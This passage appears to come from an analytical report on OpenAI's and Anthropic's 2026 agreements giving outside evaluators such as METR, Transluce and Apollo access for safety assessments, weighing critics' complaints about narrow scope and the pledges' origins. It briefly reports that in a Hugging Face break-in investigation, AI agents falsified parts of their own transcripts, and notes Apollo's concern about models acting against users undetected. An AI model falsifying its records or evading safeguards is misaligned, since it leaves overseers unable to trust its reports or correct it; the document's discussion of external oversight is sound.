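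Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. He welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had picked good partners, but pointed out that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can publish findings on whether Anthropic follows its own. This difference matters more than office space or the number of weeks, because a company can have good safety rules and ignore them.

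Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called the terms of METR's project at OpenAI "extremely narrow". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's own proposal for assessing alignment was broader. According to Mother Jones, METR had written in October that evaluators would ideally have about the same access to a company's code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Calvin still considered the four projects a reasonable first step.

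The three dismissed researchers were harsher. Tomek Korbak, formerly METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise" by Altman. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer. The published terms support the two men's main point, though both have reason to resent OpenAI.

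Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much about what evaluators examine. By that standard, Anthropic's scheme isn't fully independent either, because Anthropic chose METR and decides which evaluators reach the higher tiers.

In its defence, OpenAI said embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. It said it had tried to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments, and expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

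An agreed scope lets OpenAI prepare the right records in advance. Six people with a specific question are also less likely to be overwhelmed by documents than they would be with access to almost everything. Krell's objection to Anthropic's scheme therefore partly supports OpenAI's approach.

But a fixed scope works best when both sides already know where the danger is. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and its colleagues discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI could keep most of the benefit of a clear starting question while letting evaluators investigate what they find. Transluce has a limited version of this freedom. It can request more material, and although OpenAI can refuse, Transluce can tell the public.

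OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. It may still do so, since it called these agreements a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027. That follow-up would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, but the two sides have not settled the details.

In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale raised the same concern. The article may describe either a new restriction or, belatedly, the November terms, which already limited Apollo to agreed models and periods, so it is too early to say that OpenAI went back on its agreement with Apollo.

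### Why the companies agreed

Altman was clearly responding to Anthropic with OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI linked its later agreements to the White House accord as well, writing that the assessments "also support our commitments" under it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but the quoted words don't establish that. The accord can't explain the original pledges, because the companies made them more than two weeks before anyone signed it.

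Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The choice is convenient for OpenAI, because its November agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall well short of the pledge.

The summer's security incidents probably explain the timing, though the order of events alone can't prove it. Amodei and Altman made their pledges 17 days after METR and Redwood Research published their report on the break-in at Hugging Face, when public concern about AI was high. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) then used the incident to argue for embedded evaluators. It argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

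California sued OpenAI around the time of the November announcement, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit may have affected how OpenAI presented the agreements, but it did not prompt the negotiations, which were under way by early October.

Evaluators had asked for earlier and deeper access long before the 2026 agreements. In January 2025, METR published a piece, linked in Apollo's article, on the dangers of models before their public release. METR made the same argument again when it tested GPT-5 that August. Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR more access over the following year, but neither promised employee-like access until September 2026.

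Evaluators influenced the terms of these agreements. The most direct evidence is OpenAI's statement that it developed its rules for embedded assessments with input from the assessors. Transluce will describe the conditions of its work using AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Anthropic's rule on redactions closely matches what METR asked for. But METR published its conditions only a day before Anthropic's announcement, so any influence must have come through their private talks.

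No comparable statement links the agreements to evaluators' earlier remarks about having only days or weeks to test. By September 2026, Apollo was objecting mainly to the stage at which evaluators get access, which more days with a finished model would not have changed.
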